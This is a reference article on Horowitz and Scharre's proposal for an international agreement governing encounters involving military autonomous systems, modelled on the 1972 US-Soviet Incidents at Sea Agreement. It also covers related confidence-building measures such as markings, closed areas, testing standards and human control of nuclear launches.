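# Horowitz and Scharre's proposal for an international autonomous incidents agreement

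## The 2021 report and the naval agreement it took as its model

An international autonomous incidents agreement would set rules for what military drones, robot ships and similar machines should do when they meet another country's forces outside war. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed it in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Their main model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing and colliding with each other.

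The agreement is one of thirteen measures in the report. Horowitz and Scharre offered all thirteen as "preliminary concepts for future research, discussion, and examination" and wrote that they were not advocating any one in particular.

Both men had worked on defence policy in the Pentagon. Scharre, a former Army Ranger who directed CNAS's technology programme, had led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Horowitz was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and an adjunct fellow at CNAS. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the project. The two men drew on workshops held in Washington, at Oxford and Stanford, and online in 2019 and 2020. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the proposals are Horowitz and Scharre's own.

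### Confidence-building measures

Horowitz and Scharre class the agreement as a confidence-building measure (CBM), a step that states take, alone or together, to lower the risk of unintended war. They adapt a classification from Marie-France Desjardins's 1997 book *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, which sorts CBMs into four groups: sharing information and communicating; admitting inspectors and observers; agreeing on "rules of the road" for military operations; and limiting the readiness or operations of forces. INCSEA consists mostly of rules of the road, with some exchange of information.

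Horowitz and Scharre define arms control as forgoing certain weapons, or certain features or uses of weapons, at any stage from research to employment. A confidence-building measure (CBM) need not remove any weapons. The two sometimes overlap, since a CBM that limits operations also limits how a state employs its weapons. Horowitz and Scharre left arms control to be addressed in other work. They also thought it unreasonable to expect militaries to give up AI altogether, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the computer or the internal combustion engine than a missile.

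The precedents come from the Cold War. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. The leaders first used it in 1967, during the Six-Day War, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) in 1972, and in 1975 a European security conference in Helsinki made confidence-building measures (CBMs) a formal part of diplomacy.

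Later confidence-building measures (CBMs) have a mixed record. India and China had border CBMs but still fought along their Himalayan frontier in 2020. Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably kept the death toll down, because both sides mostly held to the practice of not using firearms. In cyberspace, where the United States, China and Russia have no clearly shared interest in restraint, attempts at common rules have achieved little. On this account, a CBM depends on an interest that both sides already share. For autonomous systems, the obvious candidate is avoiding accidental war.

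### Why autonomous systems make encounters riskier

An autonomous system is a machine that performs some tasks and makes some decisions without a human directing each one. Uncrewed vehicles have already been involved in confrontations between states. China seized a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, and Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance aircraft in June 2019. Horowitz and Scharre worry about what will happen as such vehicles make more of their own decisions.

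One problem is that machine learning systems are brittle. They can outperform people in conditions that resemble their training data and then fail abruptly when conditions change. Militaries have little data on rare events such as crises between armed states, and each crisis differs from the last.

A human officer also works from a commander's intentions. An officer ordered to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" can decide that a particular provocation does not justify firing. Horowitz and Scharre held that the AI of the time could not make this kind of judgment. An autonomous system follows its programming even when its rules no longer make sense. A government that sends one into a crisis therefore commits itself in advance to certain responses in situations its commanders cannot fully foresee, and this can go badly even if the system does not malfunction.

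Horowitz and Scharre's claim about broad orders is dated. They supported it with a critique of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and later language models do act on loosely worded instructions. This doesn't settle whether a machine would judge a naval provocation as a sensible officer would, but their other worries do not depend on the answer.

One of those worries is that militaries may be unable to recall an autonomous vehicle. They want autonomy partly so that a vehicle can carry on when it loses contact with its operators, but until contact is restored nobody can call it back, even if political leaders have agreed to a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre admit that this is an old problem and cite the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because they had not heard that their negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

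Autonomous systems also make intent ambiguous. If an uncrewed boat opens fire, the state under attack has to guess whether a leader ordered the attack or the software did something its owners never wanted. Human crews create the same doubt, since a captain may exceed orders, but with a machine it is also unclear whether any person intended the attack at all.

Two autonomous systems could also react to each other in ways that neither side planned. Horowitz and Scharre point to sudden crashes in financial markets, and to a book about flies whose price on Amazon rose above $23 million in 2011 because simple pricing programs reacted to each other. In combat, such exchanges could happen too fast for people to keep up, which some American writers call "hyperwar" and some Chinese writers call a battlefield "singularity". Militaries that fear falling behind a rival may also field systems before testing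 them properly.

Any of this could cause accidental escalation, in which a conflict grows out of a mishap, or inadvertent escalation, in which it grows because a deliberate act has unforeseen effects. Rules of conduct can reduce some of these dangers more than others, since they can make a machine's behaviour easier to predict and interpret but cannot restore a lost radio link.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

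During the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going fleet, which met the US Navy at close quarters around the world. Ships shouldered each other, aircraft flew low over decks, and crews rehearsed attacks on the other side's vessels. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) describes Soviet warships colliding with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan while the Walker kept them away from an aircraft carrier's flight operations. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making another pass by the carrier USS Essex, and all of the bomber's crew died.

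By then the United States had already proposed talks, in March 1968 according to the Federation of American Scientists, or in April according to the naval historian David Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Each meeting lasted nine days, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit in Moscow.

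Horowitz and Scharre get two details of this history wrong. They write that the two governments had been negotiating since 1967 and signed INCSEA as part of SALT I, the first US-Soviet agreement to limit strategic nuclear arms. The American proposal came in 1968, and negotiations began in 1971. INCSEA was also a separate agreement. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* has its own number in the official treaty series and took effect on the day it was signed. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, the historian Richard Moss counts INCSEA among nearly a dozen agreements from the summit and says the big arms control deals overshadowed it.

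The correction matters a little to anyone who wants to copy INCSEA. It took more than two years to get the Soviet government to agree to talks. Naval staffs then worked out the text in less than three weeks of meetings, apart from the bargaining over missiles.

The terms concern conduct only, and neither navy gave up a ship or a weapon. Pedrozo and the Federation of American Scientists set them out as follows:

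- Commanders observe the letter and spirit of the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea.
- Ships operating close together stay well clear of one another. They do not hinder the other side's formations, or its ships while those are launching aircraft or taking on supplies, and formations do not manoeuvre in busy shipping lanes.
- A ship that is watching another keeps a safe distance and avoids "embarrassing or endangering" it.
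- Ships do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing vessels or shine lights on the other side's bridge.
- Pilots approach with the greatest caution and do not stage mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
- Ships in sight of each other use recognised international signals, including one that warns of submarines exercising below.
- Each side gives notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft.

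Much of the naval agreement depends on a commander's judgement. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused. The Soviets gave way on the promise that the two sides could return to the question. It was still open 45 years later, when Moss suggested that fixed distances for aircraft might now make sense because radar and GPS make them easy to measure. A phrase like "well clear" is easier for a trained officer to apply than for a programmer to code, and anyone drafting similar rules for machines would face the same dispute.

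The agreement also gave the two navies a way to complain. They pass information about incidents through the naval attachés in each capital, and delegations meet every year to review the record. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) says INCSEA succeeded partly because naval officers, rather than career diplomats, ran it. The first review, in Washington in May 1973, led to a protocol in which both governments promised not to stage mock attacks on each other's non-military ships.

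### How well INCSEA worked

The most specific figure for INCSEA's effect is a fall from a hundred incidents a year to forty, two years after the agreement came into force. Pedrozo gives this figure, crediting a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, writes that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the first decade, and Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. For their account of INCSEA, Horowitz and Scharre cite a 1985 article in the journal *International Security* by Sean Lynn-Jones, who called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control".

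These numbers are weak evidence. A review of Winkler's later book, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, mentions a list of some 250 adversarial encounters. At a hundred a year, that list would cover only two and a half years, so the people counting evidently defined incidents differently. Counts also depend on crews filing reports, and in 2022 the U.S. Navy told its commands that they were underreporting incidents with Russia. Even if incidents did fall after 1972, the fall coincided with détente, the general easing of relations that produced the Moscow summit, and the two navies might have behaved better without the agreement.

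Two episodes show officers using INCSEA under strain. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War, and Pedrozo partly credits the agreement for the absence of serious incidents. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States alleged six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that Moscow might then claim a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The delegation was in Moscow two weeks later, though it declined the usual lavish excursions.

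The agreement's hardest test came in September 1983, when Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese effort to recover a Korean airliner, KAL 007, that a Soviet fighter had shot down. The United States protested through the INCSEA procedure. The commander of the Pacific Fleet summed up the message as "Cut it out" and said of the Soviets, "they did." Lehman said that American pilots had also changed how they flew alongside Soviet bombers after Soviet delegates complained. Most of this testimony comes from American officials who had a stake in the agreement, but it describes specific complaints and changes in behaviour, which the annual totals do not.

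INCSEA did not prevent deliberate confrontation. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross such waters peacefully. Two Soviet warships rammed them. Each navy understood what the other was doing, so better signals would not have helped. The agreement covered the high seas, and the dispute was legal. The two governments dealt with it by negotiating a joint interpretation of the rules on innocent passage.

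Pedrozo's claim that INCSEA "all but eliminated" unsafe conduct for forty years is therefore too generous, and Russian jets have since made repeated low passes over American ships, including the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic in April 2016. Yet the two navies kept talking, and met in Moscow in May 2021 after missing a year because of the pandemic, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The U.S. Naval Institute says the agreement was still in place in December 2023.

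### Earlier versions of the idea

Others had suggested CBMs for military AI, and had mentioned INCSEA in that context, before Horowitz and Scharre did. In December 2019, Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania published a paper on how the great powers might engage one another on AI safety and security. The CNAS report cites it on building trust and on unofficial talks between academics. In autumn 2020, Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney asked in the journal *Orbis* whether CBMs had a role in military applications of AI.

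The closest precursor to the proposal was a February 2020 *New York Times* article by Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army. Zhou argued for confidence-building measures between the United States and China, including on military AI, and drew on the example of the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA). Horowitz and Scharre read the article as a sign of interest in "at least some quarters" of the Chinese military, and one officer's article can't support a much stronger conclusion.

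Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who had worked at the Pentagon during earlier maritime talks with Beijing, had already argued in 2012 against offering China its own INCSEA. Pedrozo said the 1972 agreement rested on a shared interest in free navigation, whereas American and Chinese readings of the law of the sea could not be reconciled. Pedrozo also thought the Chinese navy too weak to treat as an equal, but China then had no aircraft carrier in service. A more durable objection was that INCSEA binds navies, while most of the harassment of American ships off China came from civilian agencies and fishing boats, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered.

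## How the autonomous incidents agreement would work

Horowitz and Scharre describe the kinds of rules that states could adopt in the agreement, mainly for the air and the sea, but leave the wording to negotiators.

### The provisions

The agreement would center on rules of the road for encounters between autonomous systems and other countries' forces. The CNAS report does not list these rules, but gaps in existing agreements suggest what they would need to cover. In 2014 the United States and China signed a memorandum on safe conduct between their ships and aircraft. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, points out that its definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but it does not cover blinding an uncrewed ship's sensors or jamming the link to its operators. Its radio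 procedures also rely on equipment that an uncrewed ship may not carry.

In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, writes that the pilot's conduct would have violated INCSEA if the drone had carried a crew. A rule covering drones would have given Washington clearer grounds for complaint, but it might not have stopped the pilot, who was harassing the drone on purpose.

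States would also give notice before they sent autonomous systems into disputed areas. A navy that knows a robot boat is coming can warn its crews that nobody is aboard and that the boat may not answer a radio call. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats this exchange of information as central to the agreement and expects it to work best in peacetime. Horowitz also cautions that disclosure could reveal what a system can do or help a rival make its own systems more reliable. States would probably announce patrol boats more readily than spy drones.

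Officers from the two sides would meet to settle questions about how their autonomous systems behave, and a hotline might connect them during an incident. Horowitz and Scharre favor private military channels because officers can discuss details with less pressure to look tough in public. They concede that such talks are hardest to hold when trust is low and the need for them is greatest.

Software makes these conversations harder because, as Horowitz notes, it is difficult to show that a program's failure was an accident. A hotline would be too slow to stop two machines that exchange fire within seconds, but it could help people decide what to do next. *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn, 2023) stresses this later stage and calls for a framework that governments can use after an accident.

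Horowitz and Scharre think the agreement could be legally binding but would not have to be, and that it could be less formal than INCSEA. They want it in writing, in one document or several, so that all parties know what to expect. The United States and China signed written agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but their ships and aircraft kept having dangerous encounters. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that the effect of a new agreement would depend on its details and on how states carried it out, though they also see the earlier agreements as something to build on.

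### Prize law

The other historical model is prize law, which governed how ships treated one another in wartime. It began in the twelfth century, and European states developed it more fully between the fifteenth and the nineteenth. It applied to warships and to privateers, which were privately owned ships that a government licensed to attack enemy trade. Their captains could be away for months with no way to contact home, so they had to decide for themselves whom to stop and when to shoot. Prize law therefore settled in advance which ships they could attack, how ships had to identify themselves, how much force was lawful and when a captain could seize cargo. It also required captains to provide for the safety of the crews they captured.

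An autonomous vehicle that has lost contact with its operators resembles one of these ships, because its government is responsible for it but cannot direct it. Prize law suggests that states can agree on rules for such forces, even rules that apply in war.

One weakness of the comparison with privateers is that a machine has no financial motive to follow the law. A privateer's captain could interpret the law and had money at stake, since a prize court had to approve a capture before the captor could keep the proceeds. With autonomous systems, any incentive to follow the rules has to apply to the government that programs and deploys them.

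### Self-enforcing rules and visible behaviour

Horowitz and Scharre argue that the best rules would be self-enforcing, so that a state would hurt itself by breaking them. They give two examples from the law of war. Perfidy means abusing an enemy's trust in legal protections, for instance by pretending to surrender in order to attack. An army that does this gives its enemy a reason to ignore white flags, and its own soldiers may then be unable to surrender. An order to give "no quarter", or leave no survivors, also backfires, because enemy soldiers who expect to die if they surrender will fight to the end.

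Collision rules at sea are partly self-enforcing, because a captain who ignores them endangers their own ship and crew. This incentive is weaker for a cheap drone with nobody aboard. A government might accept losing several drones if they drove a rival's ships out of an area. Rules for machines would then need another deterrent, such as return fire or diplomatic trouble.

Horowitz and Scharre also want rules about what a machine does, because a foreign navy can see whether a boat keeps its distance or turns away when warned, but cannot see what its software will do next. This is a major obstacle to verifying arms control for autonomous weapons. Radar can check a rule that uncrewed boats stay a kilometre away from foreign warships, but no sensor can check a rule that a human must approve every change of course. Drafters would therefore have good reason to use the kind of fixed distances that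 American negotiators refused to put into INCSEA.

A machine's behaviour on an ordinary day is a poor guide to how it would behave under attack. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) therefore counts position, markings and routine conduct as things states can verify, but not the rules a machine would follow in an emergency. A software update could also change a whole fleet's behaviour overnight, so a good record is weaker evidence for a machine than for a ship's officers.

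Kerstin Vignard, of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, thought that states should not wait for verification before reducing risks. In CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), the record of a panel with Horowitz and Scharre, she warned that if states insist on verification first, "we will be waiting for years".

### The shoot-second posture

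A state that cannot get an agreement could announce rules of its own. It might declare that its autonomous ships and aircraft will return fire but will not shoot first. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "shoot-second posture" and think the result could be stable if every country adopted it. They compare the state to a driver who announces that he will keep to the right and suggests that others do the same. The announcement works if the other drivers also want to avoid a crash.

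A two-state example, created for this reference along with its numbers, shows what this stability depends on. States A and B each send an armed autonomous boat into the same waters. Each programs its boat either to hold fire unless attacked or to fire first. The table gives the payoffs for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B holds fire | B fires first |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds fire** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
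| **A fires first** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds fire, A gets 3 by holding fire and only 2 by attacking. B faces the same choice, so neither state gains by being the only one to attack. But mutual attack is stable too. If A expects B to fire first, A gets 0 by holding fire and 1 by attacking. A therefore does better to hold fire only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. A public declaration could raise that estimate if A believes it.

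If firing first at a boat that is holding fire is worth 4 instead of 2, each state does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds fire, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both states therefore attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held fire. Declarations no longer help, because each state has a reason to break its own.

The threat of return fire is meant to keep the reward for attacking low, but it can do so only if the boat, or something else on its side, survives the first shot. Shugart argues that decades of missile warfare at sea show that the side that attacks effectively first has an advantage, and that China's navy relies on missiles perhaps more than any other major navy. A shoot-second posture therefore looks safer for lightly armed patrol craft than for missile-carrying fleets in a crisis.

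So far the example assumes that the boats do what their owners intended. Suppose instead that in each encounter there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one of them fires by mistake, and that the two fleets meet 2,000 times. If the encounters are independent, the chance that no boat ever fires by mistake is 0.9999^2000, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one false shot. After a false shot, the other side's boat would follow its declared rule and fire back. The first boat, now under attack, would fire again, this time as its programmers intended, though neither government had ordered the exchange.

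Cutting the risk to about 1% over the same 2,000 encounters would require an error rate of about 1 in 200,000. Real failures would probably not be independent, because boats with the same software could fail under the same conditions. Mistakes might therefore come in clusters, perhaps during a crisis that the designers had not foreseen.

Horowitz and Scharre recognise part of this problem. Governments already let the commanders of crewed ships fire in self-defence, but a commander who suspects a mistake can wait. A state could prevent some accidental exchanges of fire by requiring a human to approve return fire. But a boat that had lost contact with its operators would then be unable to respond, and a rival who knew this might try jamming the link before attacking.

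### Marking systems and closing off areas

Horowitz and Scharre discuss two companion measures that could make encounters less ambiguous. Militaries could mark their vehicles to show how autonomous they are, using paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts. Pilots already signal in a similar way when they tip a wing to show another aircraft the missiles underneath. States could also reserve certain types of vehicle for certain kinds of behaviour, much as only some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons.

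A marking that shows whether a vehicle is autonomous, such as a painted stripe, is easier to fake than a missile under a wing. A state might label a remotely controlled boat as autonomous to keep other ships away, or label an autonomous boat as remotely controlled to make its actions look deliberate. Horowitz and Scharre write that markings would be useful only if states had strong reasons to be truthful and little to gain from deception. They do not identify a marking that meets this condition.

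Even an honest marking might confuse people. A vehicle may navigate by itself but fire only on a human's command, and it may switch between modes during a mission, so "levels of autonomy" do not describe it well. Operators have misunderstood their own automated systems, with fatal results. Horowitz and Scharre cite the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and say that a similar misunderstanding may have contributed when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a US Navy F-18 in 2003. A foreign crew would know much less about a machine than its operators do, and a signal that the crew trusted but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

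A simpler signal may be more useful. Shugart suggests that states agree on a way to announce that an uncrewed vehicle has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. The owner would have a reason to send this warning truthfully, because it might keep another navy from treating a fault as an attack. A vehicle could broadcast the warning automatically when it lost its radio link, but it would be less likely to do so when its software had misjudged a situation, because the software would not detect the error.

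The other companion measure would keep autonomous systems out of some areas. Horowitz and Scharre mention demilitarised zones, airliner routes, places where territorial claims overlap, and exclusive economic zones (the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast where the coastal state controls the resources). Outsiders can check compliance with this kind of rule fairly easily, at least for vehicles that radar can detect.

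Governments would find it hardest to agree on closed areas where those areas are most needed. A government that withdraws its drones from disputed waters may seem to weaken its claim to them, and a navy that stays out of another country's economic zone may seem to give up its freedom of navigation. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect closed areas to work best where governments accept that a dispute exists and already have measures to keep their forces apart. Shugart doubts that Washington and Beijing would agree on permanent areas and proposes a narrower rule under which either side could announce, during a crisis, an area where its uncrewed vehicles would operate unarmed.

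### The submarine's warning

Horowitz and Scharre's main example of failure also comes from prize law. A warship that wanted to sink a merchant vessel was supposed to stop it first and get the people aboard to safety. A surface ship could do this, but a submarine had to come up, giving up the concealment that made it effective and exposing itself to damage from even a lightly armed merchant ship.

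German submarines sank more than 5,000 Allied and neutral ships in the First World War, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025). One of them sank the liner Lusitania in 1915, killing 1,198 people. After the war, governments restated the old rule instead of adapting it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 barred submarines, like surface warships, from sinking a merchant ship before its passengers and crew were safe, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Another conference confirmed the rule in 1936, but navies waged unrestricted submarine warfare in every theatre of the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted the German admiral Karl Doenitz on charges that included the submarine campaign but added no prison time for it.

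The equivalent mistake today would be a rule that removed the reason for using an autonomous system. An underwater drone that had to surface and show a light whenever a warship came near would be useless for most of what navies want it to do. A requirement for constant radio contact would defeat much of the purpose of autonomy. The comparison has limits, because prize law failed during wars for survival, while Horowitz and Scharre are mainly concerned with peacetime and the period before a conflict, when states give up less by showing restraint. But a rule that worked only in calm periods would fail in the crises that worry Horowitz and Scharre most.

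Other declarations would fail because nobody would believe them. Horowitz and Scharre's example is a government that claims to have built a "dead hand", a machine that will start a war if a rival takes a specified step and that no leader can stop. The rival could not inspect the software and would have good reason to suspect that the leaders had kept an off switch. A promise that a patrol boat will return fire is easier to believe, because the government risks much less by keeping it.

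## The report's other measures: testing, shared principles and human control of nuclear weapons

The incidents agreement, the markings and the closed areas are three of the thirteen measures in the CNAS report. Of the other ten, four would get governments and experts to discuss military AI and set out principles for it, four concern testing and safety research, and two would keep people in charge of nuclear weapons.

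### Principles, dialogues and a code of conduct

The simplest step is for a state to publish principles for its own military AI. The US Defense Department did this in early 2020, when it adopted five principles that an advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, had proposed. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

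Horowitz and Scharre think that officials who want more caution can cite such principles in internal arguments, and that other governments may take them as a sign that a state understands the risks. But a government that publicly endorses AI ethics while using AI for repression damages its own credibility, and it also weakens the norm if other states don't object.

Academics from rival countries were already holding unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues, when the report came out. The participants cannot commit their governments to anything, which keeps both the risks and the benefits small, but some may later enter government and take what they learned with them. Direct talks between militaries could achieve more. Officers could ask about a rival's investment in nuclear automation as well as about a robot boat.

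Horowitz and Scharre see three drawbacks to a written code of conduct for military AI, the most ambitious of these four measures. A vague code might reduce the momentum for more specific agreements. Disputes over details might make the talks fail or lead governments to set up rival forums, as arguably happened with rules for cyberspace. And a state that gave up a capability because it trusted the code would be vulnerable if a rival cheated. They think this last risk is greater for democracies, which are more likely to keep the agreements they sign. They therefore lean towards an informal code that does not restrain anyone's capabilities. But states would give up nothing by signing such a code, so their signatures would be weak evidence that they will keep it.

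The closest thing to such a code is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department published in February 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz writes that sixty countries have endorsed it and that it has begun to create shared norms. He was a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024, so he is partly judging the policy of a government he served. The article still listed the declaration among existing confidence-building measures in spring 2026, but the number of endorsements does not show how much weight the Trump administration gives it.

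A separate UN process in Geneva deals with lethal autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026 its expert group agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument, including a requirement for control and human judgement, as the group's chair explained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The text is not binding, and in November Russia rejected the word "negotiate", so states decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

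### Testing and the risk of helping a rival

The four testing measures are meant to keep militaries from cutting test and evaluation short for fear of falling behind a rival. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "race to the bottom" on safety and compare it to Thomas Schelling's gunslingers, each of whom draws because he expects the other to draw.

Their historical examples show how strong the pressure can be in wartime. Competition may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured before the war ended. But the German case illustrates waste better than it illustrates accidents, and neither case shows how militaries behave in peacetime.

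Horowitz and Scharre suggest that defence leaders publicly stress the importance of testing and fund it. Militaries could also publish how their test and evaluation (T&E) processes work without revealing what their weapons can do. The United States already takes a similar approach to legal reviews of new weapons, urging other countries to conduct them while keeping its own private. Like-minded states could agree on common T&E standards, although nobody could enforce or verify them. Civilian scientists could work together on AI safety, much as American and Soviet crews cooperated in the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz space mission.

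Horowitz and Scharre respond to the possible objection that an emphasis on testing discourages experiments. They say that militaries find faults through both experiments and tests, and that a delay in peacetime does little harm. They accept that delay may matter more in war, when soldiers need new equipment quickly.

A more serious problem is that if a rival learns to test its AI properly, it will have fewer accidents, but its weapons will also work better in a war. Horowitz and Scharre say that governments would have to weigh one danger against the other, but they don't discuss how.

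A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose state A can teach its rival B how to test military AI. If A helps, the yearly chance that B's systems cause a serious accident falls from *p* to *q*. Each accident costs A an amount *a*. The yearly chance of war is *w*, and in a war B's more reliable weapons would do A extra damage *c*. Helping is worthwhile if

(*p* − *q*) × *a* > *w* × *c*

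In an example with invented numbers, help cuts the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, and *a* and *c* are both 100. Help then reduces A's expected losses from accidents by 3 a year. It also adds an expected loss of 2 if the chance of war is 2%, or 5 if the chance is 5%, so A should help in the first case but not in the second. The break-even point is a 3% chance of war.

This leaves out the possibility that an accident starts a war. Suppose one accident in ten does, and A loses 1,000 in a war even if B's weapons have not improved. Preventing accidents then also cuts the chance of an accidental war from 0.4% to 0.1%, which reduces A's expected loss by another 3. With a 5% chance of war from other causes, helping reduces A's expected loss by 6 in total but adds about 5.1, so A should help after all.

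If better weapons made B even slightly more willing to fight, and the chance of war rose by a tenth of a percentage point, A would lose another 1.1, enough that it should refuse again. Nobody knows these quantities that precisely. A government that expects war will probably refuse to help, even though accidents are most likely to escalate when relations are tense.

A state can reduce the drawbacks of sharing by giving only general information, such as who must approve a test and at what stage. In the 2026 article, Horowitz looks for an AI equivalent of permissive action links, the locks that stop people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. These locks make a bomb safer without making it more destructive. Horowitz admits that it is unclear how this would work for AI. One difficulty is that a test that reveals why a drone misidentifies ships in fog also helps engineers build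 a drone that finds its targets in fog. A dependable off switch might be a closer equivalent, because it gives the owner more control without improving the drone's aim.

States have moved only slightly towards openness about testing. The Geneva elements include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and they require that people can understand its likely effects. But before the group adopted them, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Horowitz expects the United States to be especially cautious too, because of concern that China could overtake it in AI. Militaries do have their own reasons to test, because they want weapons that work. Horowitz says the difficulty of validating AI is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American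 military.

### Human control of nuclear launches

Nuclear weapons are the only area where Horowitz and Scharre suggest limits on the use of AI itself. Their first nuclear measure is an agreement to maintain "positive human control", meaning that every launch requires a human decision. The agreement would rule out a "dead hand" or any other automatic trigger, so that a malfunction could not launch a weapon by itself. Talks on the agreement might also lead newer nuclear powers to explain how they make launch decisions.

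A state might want a dead hand, described earlier as a threat that nobody would believe, for its own protection. Its leaders may fear decapitation, an attack that kills them before they can order retaliation. Their missiles might survive with nobody left to authorise their use. If warning systems reported an attack, the leaders would be under pressure to launch at once, because they could lose their only chance to retaliate if they waited to check. A dead hand would retaliate even if they were killed, so they could wait. Horowitz and Scharre therefore concede that a ban could make some states quicker to strike first or to launch on a false alarm.

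The Soviet Union reportedly developed a partly automatic system of this kind, called Perimeter, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it fully entered service. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, Perimeter would detect a nuclear attack and contact the General Staff, and if nobody responded, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. In Horowitz and Scharre's version, a relatively junior officer makes the final decision. Perimeter might therefore satisfy an agreement that required only a human decision, even though it bypassed the senior leaders who would normally make it.

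One officer's judgement can be valuable, as it was in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. But people often defer to machines. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, missing events that it failed to flag and following its wrong advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

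Some states might sign the agreement and secretly keep an automatic launch system. Horowitz and Scharre think this would put the other signatories at little disadvantage, because most states would sign only if they already meant to keep humans in charge, and so would have given nothing up. By contrast, a country that destroys missiles under a treaty is weaker if its rival hides some. This is a good argument about the balance of power, but a cheater's system could still malfunction and launch at a country that had kept its word, a danger the agreement would neither create nor remove.

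### What governments have promised

The clearest American statement before the CNAS report came from an individual officer, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and in 2019 rejected the idea of an American dead hand. Formal commitments followed in 2022. In its Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." on nuclear use. In July of that year, the United States, Britain and France submitted a working paper on responsible nuclear practices to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

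China joined the United States in a shorter statement in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Horowitz cites this statement and the 2022 working paper as evidence that all four countries will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons.

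The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but, unlike the American review, not the information behind that decision. A president could comply with it while relying on a warning checked only by an algorithm trained mostly on simulated attacks.

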